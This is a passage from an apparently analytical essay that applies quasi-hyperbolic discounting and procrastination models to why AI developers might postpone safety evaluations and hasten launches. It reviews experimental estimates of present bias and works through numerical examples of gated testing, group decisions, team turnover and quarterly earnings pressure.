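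### How strong present bias is in people

The most direct way to measure β is to ask people to plan some unpleasant work, then ask them again on the day they have to do it. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) did this with 102 people from a laboratory's subject pool at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants copied rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters and completed lines in Tetris. A single task took a little under a minute.

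In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week they divided them again, without seeing their earlier answers. The exchange rate varied, so each task done in the second week could replace between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in the third. The computer then picked one decision at random from both weeks, and the participant had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the seven-week study received $100 at the end, so postponing work did not delay pay. Participants also did some compulsory tasks before each decision, so they knew both times how tedious the work was. This makes new information an unlikely explanation for a change of mind.

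The 80 participants in the main analysis planned on average to do 26.6 tasks in the second week. When that week came, they chose 24.1, about 9% fewer. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a β of 0.89 for effort. The same people also divided sums of money between that day and later dates. Their β for money was between 0.97 and 0.99, very close to no bias. A participant's β for effort did not predict their β for money.

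With a β of 0.89, the average participant would do O'Donoghue and Rabin's seven hours of work on April 1, but only just. Just over half of the participants were present-biased about effort, while 29% chose to do more work on the day than they had planned. Later in the study, participants were offered a way to make their original plan more likely to count. Those who accepted had earlier cut their work by 3.6 tasks on the day, compared with 0.9 for the rest, which supports the view that many of them were giving in to a temptation they recognised. However, they did not value the help much, since hardly anyone would have paid 25 cents for it.

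*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles in which people divided money or tasks between dates. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, and researchers seemed somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias. Corrected for this selective reporting, the average β for effort was between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the method.

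*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies that used a wider range of methods. Its corrected estimate of β is 0.94 for money and 0.75 for everything else, including food and effort. The bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for things that people consume, so the 0.75 figure probably overstates the bias for effort. An earlier version of the analysis, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), drew on less evidence and found a stronger bias in both cases, with a β of 0.66 for rewards other than money.

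One experiment suggests that the usual method hides much of the bias. Researchers normally ask for many decisions and carry out one at random, so each decision has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, asked people to divide 360 short counting tasks between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. When each choice had a 10% chance of taking effect, the estimated β was 1.01, which means no bias. When people knew that the choice they made on the day would take effect, it was 0.58. Decisions at work usually take effect, so the lower estimate may be more realistic. But Augenblick and colleagues found a bias even with uncertain choices, and the gap between the two estimates is so large that the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

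The next table applies these estimates to the earlier example, again with a δ of 1. The last column gives the most hours of work a person would accept two weeks from now to avoid seven hours today.

| Source | What people chose between | β | Longest later job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, corrected | Tasks | 0.90 to 0.99 | 7.1 to 7.8 hours |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Tasks | 0.89 | 7.9 hours |
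| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | Food, effort and other non-monetary rewards | 0.75 | 9.3 hours |
| Reddinger, uncertain choice | Tasks | 1.01 | 6.9 hours |
| Reddinger, certain choice | Tasks | 0.58 | 12 hours |

Most of the figures for tasks imply that people would put off work if waiting made it only slightly longer, but not if it made it much longer. Only Reddinger's figure for certain choices implies that an ordinary person would accept a lot of extra work to avoid starting today.

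### Are people biased or confused?

Much of the older evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from choices between sums of money at different dates. People typically demand a lot to wait a few weeks but little more to wait several years. Enke, Graeber and Oprea argue in *Complexity and Time* (2024) that this pattern mostly reflects how hard it is to calculate the value of a delayed payment.

To test this, they removed the delay but kept the arithmetic. Participants said how much money today they would value the same as, for example, $50 in 12 months. They also valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%, which the experimenters would pay at once. The second question has a correct answer, about $31, that doesn't depend on patience. Yet people made the same kind of error as with real delays, undervaluing sums that had shrunk only a few times and overvaluing sums that had shrunk many times. The decline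 in measured impatience over longer periods was 86% as strong without any delay as with one. People who made larger errors in the arithmetic also tended to give similar answers about real delays.

When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the answers about shrinking sums, they obtained a β of 0.85. An economist who saw only that estimate would diagnose present bias, even though the questions involved no delay. In another experiment, people who were sure of their answers and gave the same ones twice showed hardly any hyperbolic pattern. The pattern grew stronger when the experimenters wrote the sums or dates as long algebraic expressions. Many of the questions that did involve delays were hypothetical, but a version with actual food-delivery vouchers gave similar results.

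This is a serious problem for estimates of β based on how impatience falls with the length of a delay, but less so for experiments that move both dates. Enke and colleagues found that pushing both payments several months into the future made people slightly more patient, as present bias implies. This did not happen with the shrinking sums, and the effect was no stronger among people who felt unsure of their answers. However, the effect was small, much smaller than the β estimated from the same data by the older method would imply.

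The experiment with Greek letters and Tetris avoids the problem in a similar way. The two workdays were a week apart both when participants planned and when they chose again, so the calculation was equally hard each time. Difficulty might make the answers more erratic, but it does not explain why people moved work away from the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin had also argued in 2015 that choices between payments reveal little about discounting, because people need not spend money on the day they receive it. Many economists had already begun to distrust the evidence that Enke and colleagues undermine most. Enke and colleagues themselves ask whether complexity also distorts choices about effort or food, and that question is still open.

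People may also abandon plans for work for reasons other than present bias. Breig, Gibson and Shrader ran an experiment in which people received information about their own past choices. Their response showed that present bias could not be the only reason they changed their minds, but it was consistent with optimism. Someone who keeps overestimating how much free time they will have next week will also keep postponing work until then.

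The two accounts predict different behaviour by AI developers. An executive who finds it hard to compare a certain delay now with an uncertain disaster in three years may misjudge the test's value, but will tend to misjudge it just as much when planning the test as on the day it is due. This confusion could lead a company to plan too little testing, but it doesn't particularly explain why a company would plan a test and then postpone it.

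### From students to executives

Most measurements of present bias come from university students and the general public. The 2021 analysis by Cheung and colleagues had only a few estimates for any other group, including entrepreneurs, who are probably the closest to the founders of AI companies. University students showed less present bias than other adults, so figures from students may understate how biased people are in general. Executives could be more or less biased. People who have spent years building a company have probably had practice in doing unpleasant things on time, but they may also have succeeded by acting quickly.

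The stakes were also tiny by comparison, since participants were deciding when to do perhaps half an hour of dull work. The 2021 analysis found no significant difference between real and hypothetical choices, which is mildly reassuring, but no experimenter can offer a choice that resembles delaying a product with billions of dollars in sales. A large sum might lead executives to think harder and follow their plans more closely, but it would also make abandoning those plans more tempting.

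The length of the delays is less of a problem. In the studies that Imai and colleagues collected, the typical gap between the two dates was about a month, roughly as long as the better testing periods before a model's release. But the present seems to be very short. Imai and colleagues mention an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of only a few hours substantially weakened the bias. If the present lasts only a day, then on the day a 20-day evaluation starts, the other 19 days of work get the same extra discount as the benefits. A long evaluation should therefore be less tempting to put off than the same amount of work done in a single day, unless the first day is by far the most unpleasant.

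Which estimates apply also depends on what the executive wants to avoid. If it is mainly lost revenue, the estimates for money are more relevant, and their β of about 0.94 is so close to 1 that present bias is unlikely to explain a long delay. The estimates for effort apply better to the work of arranging access for testers, reading through bad results and telling colleagues that the launch may have to move. In a large company, the people who set the date often don't do that work.

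## Why present bias delays costly tasks and hastens rewarding ones

Present bias can make people act too late or too soon. They may put off writing a report because the effort comes now and the benefit later, or rush into an expensive holiday because the enjoyment comes first and the bill later. A safety evaluation is like the report, and a product launch is like the holiday. The argument's second premise is that a present-biased developer would repeatedly put off an evaluation. Whether that is true depends on how the evaluation and the launch are connected.

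### Putting off a costly test

This example treats the developer, for now, as a single decision-maker. An evaluation costs it 10 whenever it runs the test, and each week of delay adds 3 to its later costs because customers are using a model with undiscovered faults. δ is 1, and β is 0.6 for a developer with present bias. A developer without present bias compares 10 for testing now with 13 for testing next week, so it tests now.

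A naive developer, which expects to have no present bias in future, discounts the later cost of 13 to 0.6 × 13 = 7.8. That is less than the cost of 10 for testing now, so it waits, intending to test next week. By then it has lost 3 that it cannot get back and faces the same choice, so it waits again. After ten weeks it has lost 30 by waiting, three times the cost of the test, and it still expects to test the following week.

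A sophisticated developer foresees this and considers how long the delay would actually last. A delay of one week counts as 7.8, two weeks as 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, and three weeks as 0.6 × 19 = 11.4. It would accept two weeks but not three, so it tests within two weeks. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows that such a plan must follow a cycle, which here calls for a test every third week until the developer runs one. The first test may be due now, next week or the week after.

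The developer has to predict its future bias almost perfectly to avoid endless delay. Suppose its β is 0.6 but it expects a β of 0.63 in future. It then believes that it would later accept a delay of one week, which would count as 8.2, but not a delay of two weeks, which would count as 10.1. It concludes that waiting now would delay the test by two weeks at most, which it finds acceptable. It keeps reasoning this way and never tests. If it expected a β of 0.62, it would see that waiting could lead to a delay of three weeks, and it would test in time. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in some situations even the slightest naivety can cause endless delay.

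For a test that costs c, with each period of delay adding w, testing now weighs c and testing next period weighs β(c + w). A naive developer waits if β(c + w) < c, which is the same as

w < c(1 − β)/β.

In the example the right-hand side is 6.67, so the developer would keep waiting even if the loss from each week of delay doubled. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, derive the same condition from a story that the economist George Akerlof told about himself. Akerlof had a parcel to send, and each day of delay meant a small loss because nobody could use its contents. Each day other things seemed more urgent, so he resolved to send it the next day. Some months later a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment, and it finally went.

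The condition compares the cost of the task with the loss from one more period of delay. It does not include the loss from never doing the task, which is why people can put off things that matter a great deal to them. The length of a period therefore matters too. With the β of 0.89 that Augenblick and colleagues estimated for effort, the developer would not wait a week, because 0.89 × 13 is 11.6, which is more than the cost of 10 today. But if it reconsiders every day, waiting until tomorrow adds only 3/7, or 0.43, and 0.89 × 10.43 is 9.3, which is less than 10. A mild present bias is therefore enough to make the developer keep postponing the test if it decides one day at a time.

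Tests can also become more expensive while a developer waits. Sarver (2024) shows in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* that a naive person will keep postponing a task as long as its cost grows by a factor of less than 1/β each period, which is 1.67 if β is 0.6. If a test's cost started at 10 and rose by half every week, and delay had no other cost, the test would cost 76 after five weeks and the developer would still be putting it off.

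In practice something usually ends the delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin call endless delay an artefact of their simple model, and mention that deadlines and experience would stop it. A developer that had postponed tests of five models in a row would have had ample opportunity to notice the pattern. But O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn slowly and rarely apply the lesson to a new situation. For example, most people know that they underestimate how long projects take, but still underestimate their current one.

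### Taking a reward too soon

In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. An unbiased person waits for the last one. A naive person with a β of 0.5 also plans to wait, but on the third Saturday that day's film is worth 8 to them and the last is worth only 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so they use the coupon then.

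A sophisticated person with the same β does worse. This person knows that the third film would be too tempting to resist, so on the second Saturday they would compare 5 now with 0.5 × 8 = 4, and go. They also foresee this, so on the first Saturday they compare 3 with 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and see the worst film of the four.

The same foresight helps with an unpleasant task. Suppose these people must miss one of the films to spend a Saturday writing a report. An unbiased person writes it on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The naive person puts it off until the last Saturday and misses the best one, while the sophisticated person writes it on the second. In both cases, sophisticated people act sooner than naive people because they do not trust themselves to behave well later.

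A developer is in a similar position to the person with the coupon if holding back a model for a few weeks would make it safer. Managers who know they would give in to pressure after one week may see little point in waiting even that long.

Sophistication can even lead people to do an unpleasant task earlier than they should. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone would write a better paper on Saturday than on Friday night, but writes it on Friday because they know that on Saturday they would give in to the temptation to leave it until Sunday. A developer might test an early checkpoint for the same reason, even though testing the final version would reveal more. This makes the theory harder to refute, since both early and late testing are compatible with present bias, depending on how well the developer foresees its own tendency to delay.

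### Ever more ambitious tests

Developers also have to decide which tests to run. *Choice and Procrastination* gives a fitting example, in which a naive person with a β of 0.6 can do only one of two tasks. Suppose the tasks are sets of safety tests. The basic set costs nothing and prevents damage of 11 in every later period. The thorough set costs 40 and prevents damage of 20 in every later period. δ is below 1 here, at 0.8, because benefits that lasted forever would otherwise add up to infinity. All the later benefits together are then worth four times one period's benefit, before the developer applies β.

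The table shows how the developer values each choice as the stakes double and then double again.

| Damage prevented per period (basic, thorough) | Basic set now | Thorough set now | Thorough set next period | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 19.2 | Runs the basic set now |
| 22, 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 | Runs nothing |
| 44, 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 | Runs the thorough set now |

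In the middle row, the thorough set has become the better one, but running it next period looks better than running it now. The developer makes the same plan every period and never runs either set. If the thorough set did not exist, the developer would run the basic one at once. Adding a better option can therefore leave the developer with no test. The developer chooses which set to plan by the total benefit, but decides whether to act now by comparing the cost with the loss from one period's delay. This can happen to anyone who is at all naive, but not to a fully sophisticated person.

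The middle row also shows that people may put off important goals more than unimportant ones. Higher stakes justify a more ambitious plan, and an ambitious plan is more tempting to postpone. Importance does not always have this effect. In the last row, the stakes are so high that the person won't accept even one period's delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the outcome depends on whether the task can keep growing. If more effort always brings some further benefit, but less and less, anyone who is patient enough and even slightly naive will do nothing.

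Safety testing may well be a task of this kind, since testers can always add another scenario, another expert or more computing time. A developer that cares a lot about the distant future would then plan the most ambitious tests and be especially likely to put them off. However, this result assumes that the developer can run only one set of tests, once, whereas a real developer can run the basic set now and the thorough one later.

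O'Donoghue and Rabin expect that people who can do a quick job first will usually do it, and then be even slower to do the proper one. Someone who has covered a leaking roof with a tarpaulin is in less of a hurry to repair it. AI developers' behavior is closer to this than to complete inaction. The gap in OpenAI's fine-tuning tests would fit the pattern if the company still meant to run the missing tests.

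### Evaluations that take several stages

A thorough evaluation takes weeks, and a developer can stop halfway. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) studies two-stage projects that bring no benefit until both stages are complete. When δ is close to 1, a naive person completes a stage only if it costs less than βw/(1 − β). This is the earlier waiting condition, rearranged and applied to the cost of one stage instead of the whole task. If β is 0.6 and each week's delay adds 3 (w = 3), the limit is 4.5.

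Suppose the evaluation still costs 10 in total. If the first stage costs 8 and the second 2, the developer never starts. If the first costs 2 and the second 8, it completes the first stage and then puts off the second forever, wasting the 2 it spent. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect the same logic to apply to longer projects. With three stages of about 3.3 each, the developer would finish because every stage would be below the limit.

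People who can choose their own schedule tend to leave the hardest part until last. Someone who has 12 hours of work and can work at most 8 hours a day will plan 4 hours today and 8 tomorrow. The easier parts of an evaluation also often come first, since testers agree on a plan before they have any bad results to report. Present bias should therefore lead developers to start some evaluations that they never finish.

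The waste is greater if early work goes out of date. A naive person may then keep repeating the first stage and never finish. This could happen to a team that builds tests for one model if a newer model makes them obsolete before the team has run them all.

Long evaluations with an even workload are much less prone to postponement. If the cost of 10 is spread over 20 working days, each day costs 0.5. A day's delay adds 0.43, so even a developer with a β of 0.6 would do a day's work without delay if it cost less than 0.64. The developer would therefore start at once and keep going.

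A deadline can lead people to abandon work they have put off. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Passing the course is worth 16. The student's β is 0.5, so future effort and rewards count for half. In the second week, doing one project now and one later counts as 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both until the third week counts as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the student waits. In the third week, doing both projects takes 9 units of effort but the reward counts as only 8, so the student drops the course. Similarly, a safety team's postponed tests may pile up just before a launch, when dropping some looks better than doing them all.

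### When the launch has to wait for the test

The calculations so far assume that the developer can launch whether or not it has tested. Under a gate, it must test first, so putting off the test also puts off the launch and loses a week of sales for each week of delay. If a week's sales are worth 8, a naive developer compares the cost of testing now, 10, with the discounted cost of testing next week, 0.6 × (10 + 8) = 10.8, and tests at once. Repeated postponement stops when the weekly loss exceeds 6.67, or two-thirds of the cost of the test. For a frontier developer, a week's delay to a major launch probably costs far more than the test, so present bias gives it little reason to start a gated evaluation late.

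The developer may, however, look for other ways to launch sooner. Suppose launching today is worth 30, and each week of delay reduces that value by 8. A full test costs 10 and delays the launch until next week. A short test costs 4 and allows a launch today, but misses faults that later cause damage of 16. Launching without a test causes damage of 9 later, plus the usual 3 for each week until the developer tests.

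| Plan | Value without present bias | Value on the day if β is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full test now, launch next week | 12 | 3.2 |
| Short test now, launch now | 10 | 16.4 |
| Launch now, full test next week | 8 | 16.8 |
| Full test next week, launch the week after | 4 | 2.4 |

A month ahead, a present-biased developer multiplies every value in the middle column by 0.6, so it ranks the plans as an unbiased developer would and schedules the full test. On the day, the two plans that launch immediately become much more attractive, but postponing the test is still the worst of the four plans.

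The developer's response depends on how strict the gate is. If a short test is enough to pass, the developer runs a short one. If managers can waive the gate, they will be tempted to waive it and launch. If nobody can shorten the test or waive the gate, the developer runs the full test on time.

Without a gate, the developer launches now and intends to test next week. By then it already has the reward from the launch, and it faces the same choice about testing as it did at the beginning, between 10 now and 7.8 later. It therefore puts off the test week after week. In this case, present bias leads to early release and late testing, as the critics of AI developers say.

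A strict gate could also delay both the test and the launch at a company with a comfortable lead. If a week's delay cost only 2 in lost sales, the developer would value starting the full test now at 6.8 and starting it next week at 9.6, so it would wait. An unbiased company would still start now. Waiting would be better evidence of present bias than rushing the test, because the company would be losing sales as well as safety.

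In the table, even a mild bias changes the plan, because the developer prefers the short test to the full one if β is below 0.95. But this assumes that the whole value of the launch arrives on launch day. Praise and relief may arrive that quickly, but most of the revenue comes over the following months. Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, found that when present-biased entrepreneurs invest depends partly on whether the payoff comes all at once or over time. If the 30 arrived in ten equal weekly parts, the developer would prefer the short test only if β were below 0.82. Most estimates of β for effort are higher than that. Present bias is therefore a more convincing explanation of rushed tests if executives care a lot about launch day itself.

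Late testing and early release could also occur even if developers' preferences don't change over time. *Option Exercise with Temptation* (Miao, 2004) explains both delay and premature action with a theory in which immediate rewards tempt people whose preferences stay consistent. In that theory, an investor may even accept a project that loses money overall if its value arrives immediately.

Present bias would lead to short tests like those of GPT-4o and o3 if a short test were enough to meet the requirement for release, though an unbiased company that feared losing customers might run them too. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a release requirement can stop a launch that is only weeks away.

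Developers are more likely to keep postponing work that no launch depends on, such as follow-up tests of a model already on sale or xAI's safety framework, which was late.

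## Whether a company can be present-biased

The calculations so far treat the developer as a single person with a single β. A real developer has a chief executive, a board, a product team and a safety team, who may each want something different. For the third premise to hold, something about these people, or how they decide together, must make the company schedule a test and then prefer a later date when the time comes. This could happen because managers are themselves present-biased, because colleagues who differ in patience reach inconsistent decisions together, or because a team favours the present when it could lose control of later decisions.

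### Managers who bring their own bias to work

The simplest possibility is that the person who schedules an evaluation is present-biased and the company accepts their schedule. Two studies of technical debt asked software professionals to weigh work now against savings later. Technical debt is programmers' name for shortcuts that save time now but make a program harder to change later. An AI developer that skimps on a safety test to launch sooner makes much the same trade.

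For *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (2019), Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to 33 developers at two large Greek software companies. The developers imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule, with five working days to use as they liked. They could spend the time on a feature planned for the next stage or on adding a software library that provided no new features but had a 60% chance of saving work over the rest of the project. They stated the smallest saving that would make them choose the library, first for a one-year project and then for projects of up to ten years.

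A saving of 8.3 days would offset the five days of work on average, because 0.6 × 8.3 is 5. Developers' answers ranged from 1 day to 80. They typically demanded a larger saving from a longer project, which Becker and colleagues interpret as discounting. The median annual discount rate was about 70% when the project grew from one year to two, but about 40% by the fifth year, a decline typical of hyperbolic discounting. Three developers at one of the companies did not discount.

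Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues repeated the questionnaire in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (2019) with 129 people in six countries, 116 of them professionals. The discount rate again fell with delay, and answers ranged from 1 day to 700 days. People who had been responsible for more kinds of work, such as testing, software design and project management, discounted less. Age, training and years of work made no measurable difference. Breadth of experience was the only one of five background factors significantly linked to discounting, so the result could be due to chance.

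Neither study shows present bias, because no participant made a plan and then reconsidered it on the day, and the participants may not have been discounting at all. The library saves work throughout the project, so a developer might reasonably expect it to save the time spent adopting it every year. One participant wrote that the library should return the days invested "at least over every year". That developer would ask for twice as many days from a two-year project as from a one-year project, and five times as many from a five-year project. Becker and colleagues calculate the discount rate as the logarithm of the ratio between two answers, divided by the number of years between them. This gives ln 2 ÷ 1, or 69%, between one and two years, and ln 5 ÷ 4, or 40%, between one and five years. These are almost exactly the median rates in the Greek study, even though this developer does not discount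 the future at all. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the studies weak evidence about impatience in software companies. Becker and colleagues leave open what causes the pattern and whether to call it a bias.

The experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, in which people did put off work they had planned, is a better guide. AI executives may well have a β close to the 0.89 it found for effort. It is less clear whether their bias affects the company's schedule, since companies employ project managers to prevent such delays by keeping calendars and chasing late work. A safety team also has little to gain by putting off a test, because its members work the same hours whichever model they are testing.

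A person's present bias therefore matters mainly when they dread part of the evaluation and can change its date. This could be a research manager who must give up computing power to the testers, or an executive who would have to tell colleagues that the launch may slip. People seem less reluctant to schedule unpleasant work for others than for themselves. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier study in which developers were more willing to recommend repairing technical debt when the code was part of someone else's project.

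A company may also find it harder to postpone a launch than an evaluation. Marketing staff, customers and investors may all be waiting for the launch and will complain if it is late, while often only a few people know when an evaluation was supposed to start. For example, the early invitations to GPT-4o's launch party gave many people a reason to defend the launch date. In such a company, good project management could make things worse by keeping the launch on time while the evaluation before it slipped.

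### Patient and impatient colleagues

A group can change its mind as a date approaches even if none of its members would. Suppose two executives run a developer. One is impatient, with a δ of 0.5, and the other is patient, with a δ of 0.9. Neither is present-biased. They decide by averaging the values they each put on a proposal. An evaluation costs 10 and brings a benefit of 13.5 one period later.

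| | Impatient executive | Patient executive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an outcome now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight one period from now | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weight two periods from now | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Net value of testing now | −3.25 | 2.15 | −0.55 |
| Net value of testing next period | −1.625 | 1.935 | 0.155 |

The benefit of testing now counts as 13.5 × 0.7 = 9.45, less than the cost of 10, so they refuse. For a test next period, the cost counts as 7 and the benefit as 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.155, so they approve it. When the next period arrives, they repeat the first calculation and refuse again.

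The impatient executive always opposes the test and the patient one always supports it, but the strength of their preferences depends on when the test happens. Moving it to the next period halves the impatient executive's objection, because that executive cares much less about the next period than about this one. The same move reduces the patient executive's support by only a tenth.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this happens in any group that adds up its members' values, provided that at least two members with different discount factors have some influence. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group discounts hyperbolically, giving an outcome x periods away a weight of 1/(1 + x). They also showed that, however a group combines its members' preferences, if it always respects their unanimous wishes and stays consistent over time,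 it must follow the preferences of one member alone. Company boards are among their examples, since directors differ in age and in what they have invested.

Jackson and Yariv (2014) also tested the idea in the laboratory. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* describes an experiment in which participants acted as planners, choosing payoffs over time for other people who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the planners made present-biased choices, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. About a third of the planners maximised the total payoff, while the rest also cared about how evenly it was divided. Their choices affected only other people, so their own impatience for a reward is unlikely to explain the bias. But a single person weighing other people's interests is not much like a committee, where members argue, bargain and try to get their way.

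The strength of the effect depends on how much the members' patience differs over the period in question. The two executives' average weights of 0.7 and 0.53 match those of a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a β of 0.7²/0.53, or 0.92, which is close to the estimate for individuals. But this requires one executive to halve the value of everything one period away, which is conceivable if a period is a year but hardly if it is a week. If 0.5 and 0.9 are yearly discount factors, the weekly ones are about 0.987 and 0.998, and the same calculation gives a β of 0.99997. The executives would then change their minds from one week to the next only if the test's costs and benefits were within about 0.003% of each other. Differences in patience could therefore explain why a company keeps moving an ambitious safety project to next year's budget, but not why a test slips from one week to the next.

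The result is different in an extreme case that Jackson and Yariv discuss, where some members of a group care only about immediate gratification. If people with a fifth of the influence at a developer cared only about the current week, the company's β would be 0.8 even for weekly decisions. A product manager whose reputation depends on this week's launch might come close to that attitude, at least until the launch is over.

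How the group decides also matters. If the two executives asked a third to break the tie, and that person also discounted exponentially, they would vote the same way every time and the decision would never reverse. But Jackson and Yariv also prove that, with enough options, a majority may prefer the first plan to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A chief executive with the final say avoids both the reversals and this cycle. Dario Amodei can presumably commit Anthropic to a six-week delay on his own, though he is unlikely to set the date of every test.

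A group can also stay consistent by changing its members' relative influence over time. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes a rule for doing so. In the example, the executives would keep to their plan if the patient one had about 64% of the influence when the test came due, instead of half. This produces the same decision as treating last period's plan as binding. Many companies do something similar when they require a new reason before anyone can reopen an approved schedule. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) mentions other solutions, in which the group does not always have to respect unanimous wishes.

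### Teams that may lose control

Political economists have another explanation for delay, which doesn't require anyone to be biased or to disagree about how to discount the future. Governments often put off projects that everyone knows are worthwhile. In *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, Furusawa and Lai (2013) give the example of New Orleans, where the government failed for years to strengthen the city's defences before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, even though the public knew a severe storm could flood the city. They argue that the party in power favours the present because it may be out of office later.

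The same reasoning can apply to a team inside a company. Suppose a team controls a decision today and has a chance p of being in control in any later period. It gives outcomes their full weight while it is in control, but only a weight of k, which is less than 1, while someone else is. Others may then get the credit, or spend the savings on projects the team does not care about. An outcome today has a weight of 1. An outcome x periods from now has an expected weight of

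δˣ[p + (1 − p)k].

This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = p + (1 − p)k. If p is 0.6 and k is 0.5, β is 0.8. β is 1 if the team is certain to keep control, or if it cares as much about outcomes under its successors as about outcomes under its own control.

Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, derive an equivalent formula for environmental policy. In their model, β falls when power changes hands more often and when a party values money much more in office than in opposition. Economists have known since about 1990 that political turnover makes policy inconsistent over time, and Harstad and Kessler credit later work by Amador, by Chatterjee and Eyigungor, and by Harstad with connecting it to this kind of discounting. Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, argues that politicians may respond by investing in green technologies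 that encourage their successors to act sustainably. A safety team that expected to lose influence could similarly build automated tests that the next team could easily run.

In Furusawa and Lai's model, this bias can block or delay projects that would benefit society. Two parties take turns in office, and either can carry out a project that has a single upfront cost and yields a benefit of 1 in every period, starting at once. With a δ of 0.9, the benefits are worth 10 in total, so society gains if the cost is below 10. Suppose each party has an even chance of being in office in any later period and gets nothing from the project while in opposition. The later benefits are worth 9 in total, and the party in power expects to get half of that plus 1 today, so it values the project at 5.5. If the cost is between 5.5 and 10, neither party will ever carry out the project. If it is between about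 1.8 and 5.5, each party would rather leave the project to the other, and some delay is likely.

A party with an 80% chance of holding office in each later period would pay up to 8.2. A government that expects to stay in power is therefore more willing to pay for expensive projects. The same might be true of a safety chief who expects to keep the job.

Furusawa and Lai point out that a government that fears losing power, unlike one that is merely short-sighted, may sincerely want the project done, but later and perhaps by someone else. Teams at an AI developer could feel the same about a thorough evaluation if a reorganisation might give the next model to a different group.

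But companies differ from two-party politics because a manager who leaves rarely returns, whereas a party that loses an election can win the next one. Suppose a manager has a 1% chance of leaving for good each week and stops caring about the company after that. The manager then gives an outcome x weeks away a weight of (0.99δ)ˣ. This is exponential discounting with a slightly lower δ, so the manager is more impatient but not present-biased. A manager who still cares a little after leaving would have some present bias, but over a few weeks it would be tiny. Many employees of AI companies also own shares, which give them a reason to care what happens after they leave.

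The formula for β fits better where control changes hands quickly and can return, for example if product teams take turns using a limited supply of chips. This seems more likely at a very large developer than at a small one, but developers don't disclose how often they reassign chips this way.

For a test that slips by days or weeks, personal bias is therefore the most plausible source of a company's present bias. It requires that one reluctant person can move the date and that nobody else objects. How common this is at AI developers is unknown, but it is a much weaker requirement than the whole company having a β of its own. Changes of control and disagreement about patience could matter more for work that slips by years.

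### Quarterly targets

Investors can also make a company neglect the future, which looks much like present bias from outside. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains how this can happen even when everyone is rational. Managers give up good investments to raise current earnings, hoping that investors will value the company more highly. Investors are not fooled, because they expect this and allow for it. But if a manager stopped, investors would still assume that the now lower earnings were inflated and would undervalue the company, so managers keep doing it.

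Many executives admit to making such trades. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78% of those surveyed would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth, and that companies would sacrifice value to meet a short-run earnings target because the market reacts severely when they miss one. The survey is more than 20 years old and did not ask about safety, but such a company might cut safety evaluations, because they lower this quarter's earnings and investors cannot easily see what they prevented.

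Managers can anticipate the pressure to meet quarterly targets, so it need not make them change their plans. In January, a manager knows that investors will watch the results for the quarter ending in March. If testing would delay a launch until April and hurt those results, the manager can plan a shorter test from the start. The plan would change only if something unexpected happened, such as weak sales in February. Quarterly targets can therefore explain why a company tests too little, but they do not by themselves explain why it would repeatedly postpone a test it had meant to run.

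Anthropic became exposed to this pressure on November 19, 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) describes investors' fears of an AI bubble. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 11 days after the listing, and its shares rose. That is a hopeful sign, but investors had not yet seen how the delay would affect earnings. The listing changed whom Anthropic's managers answer to, but not how they personally weigh today against next week. If the company's evaluations become shorter over the next few quarters, pressure from investors will be a more natural explanation than present bias.

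## When the harm falls on other people

The argument's fourth premise is that present bias can explain why a developer puts off a safety evaluation even though the delay, unlike putting off a visit to the dentist, mostly endangers other people. The developer may instead be delaying because it cares little about those people, however much it cares about its own future.

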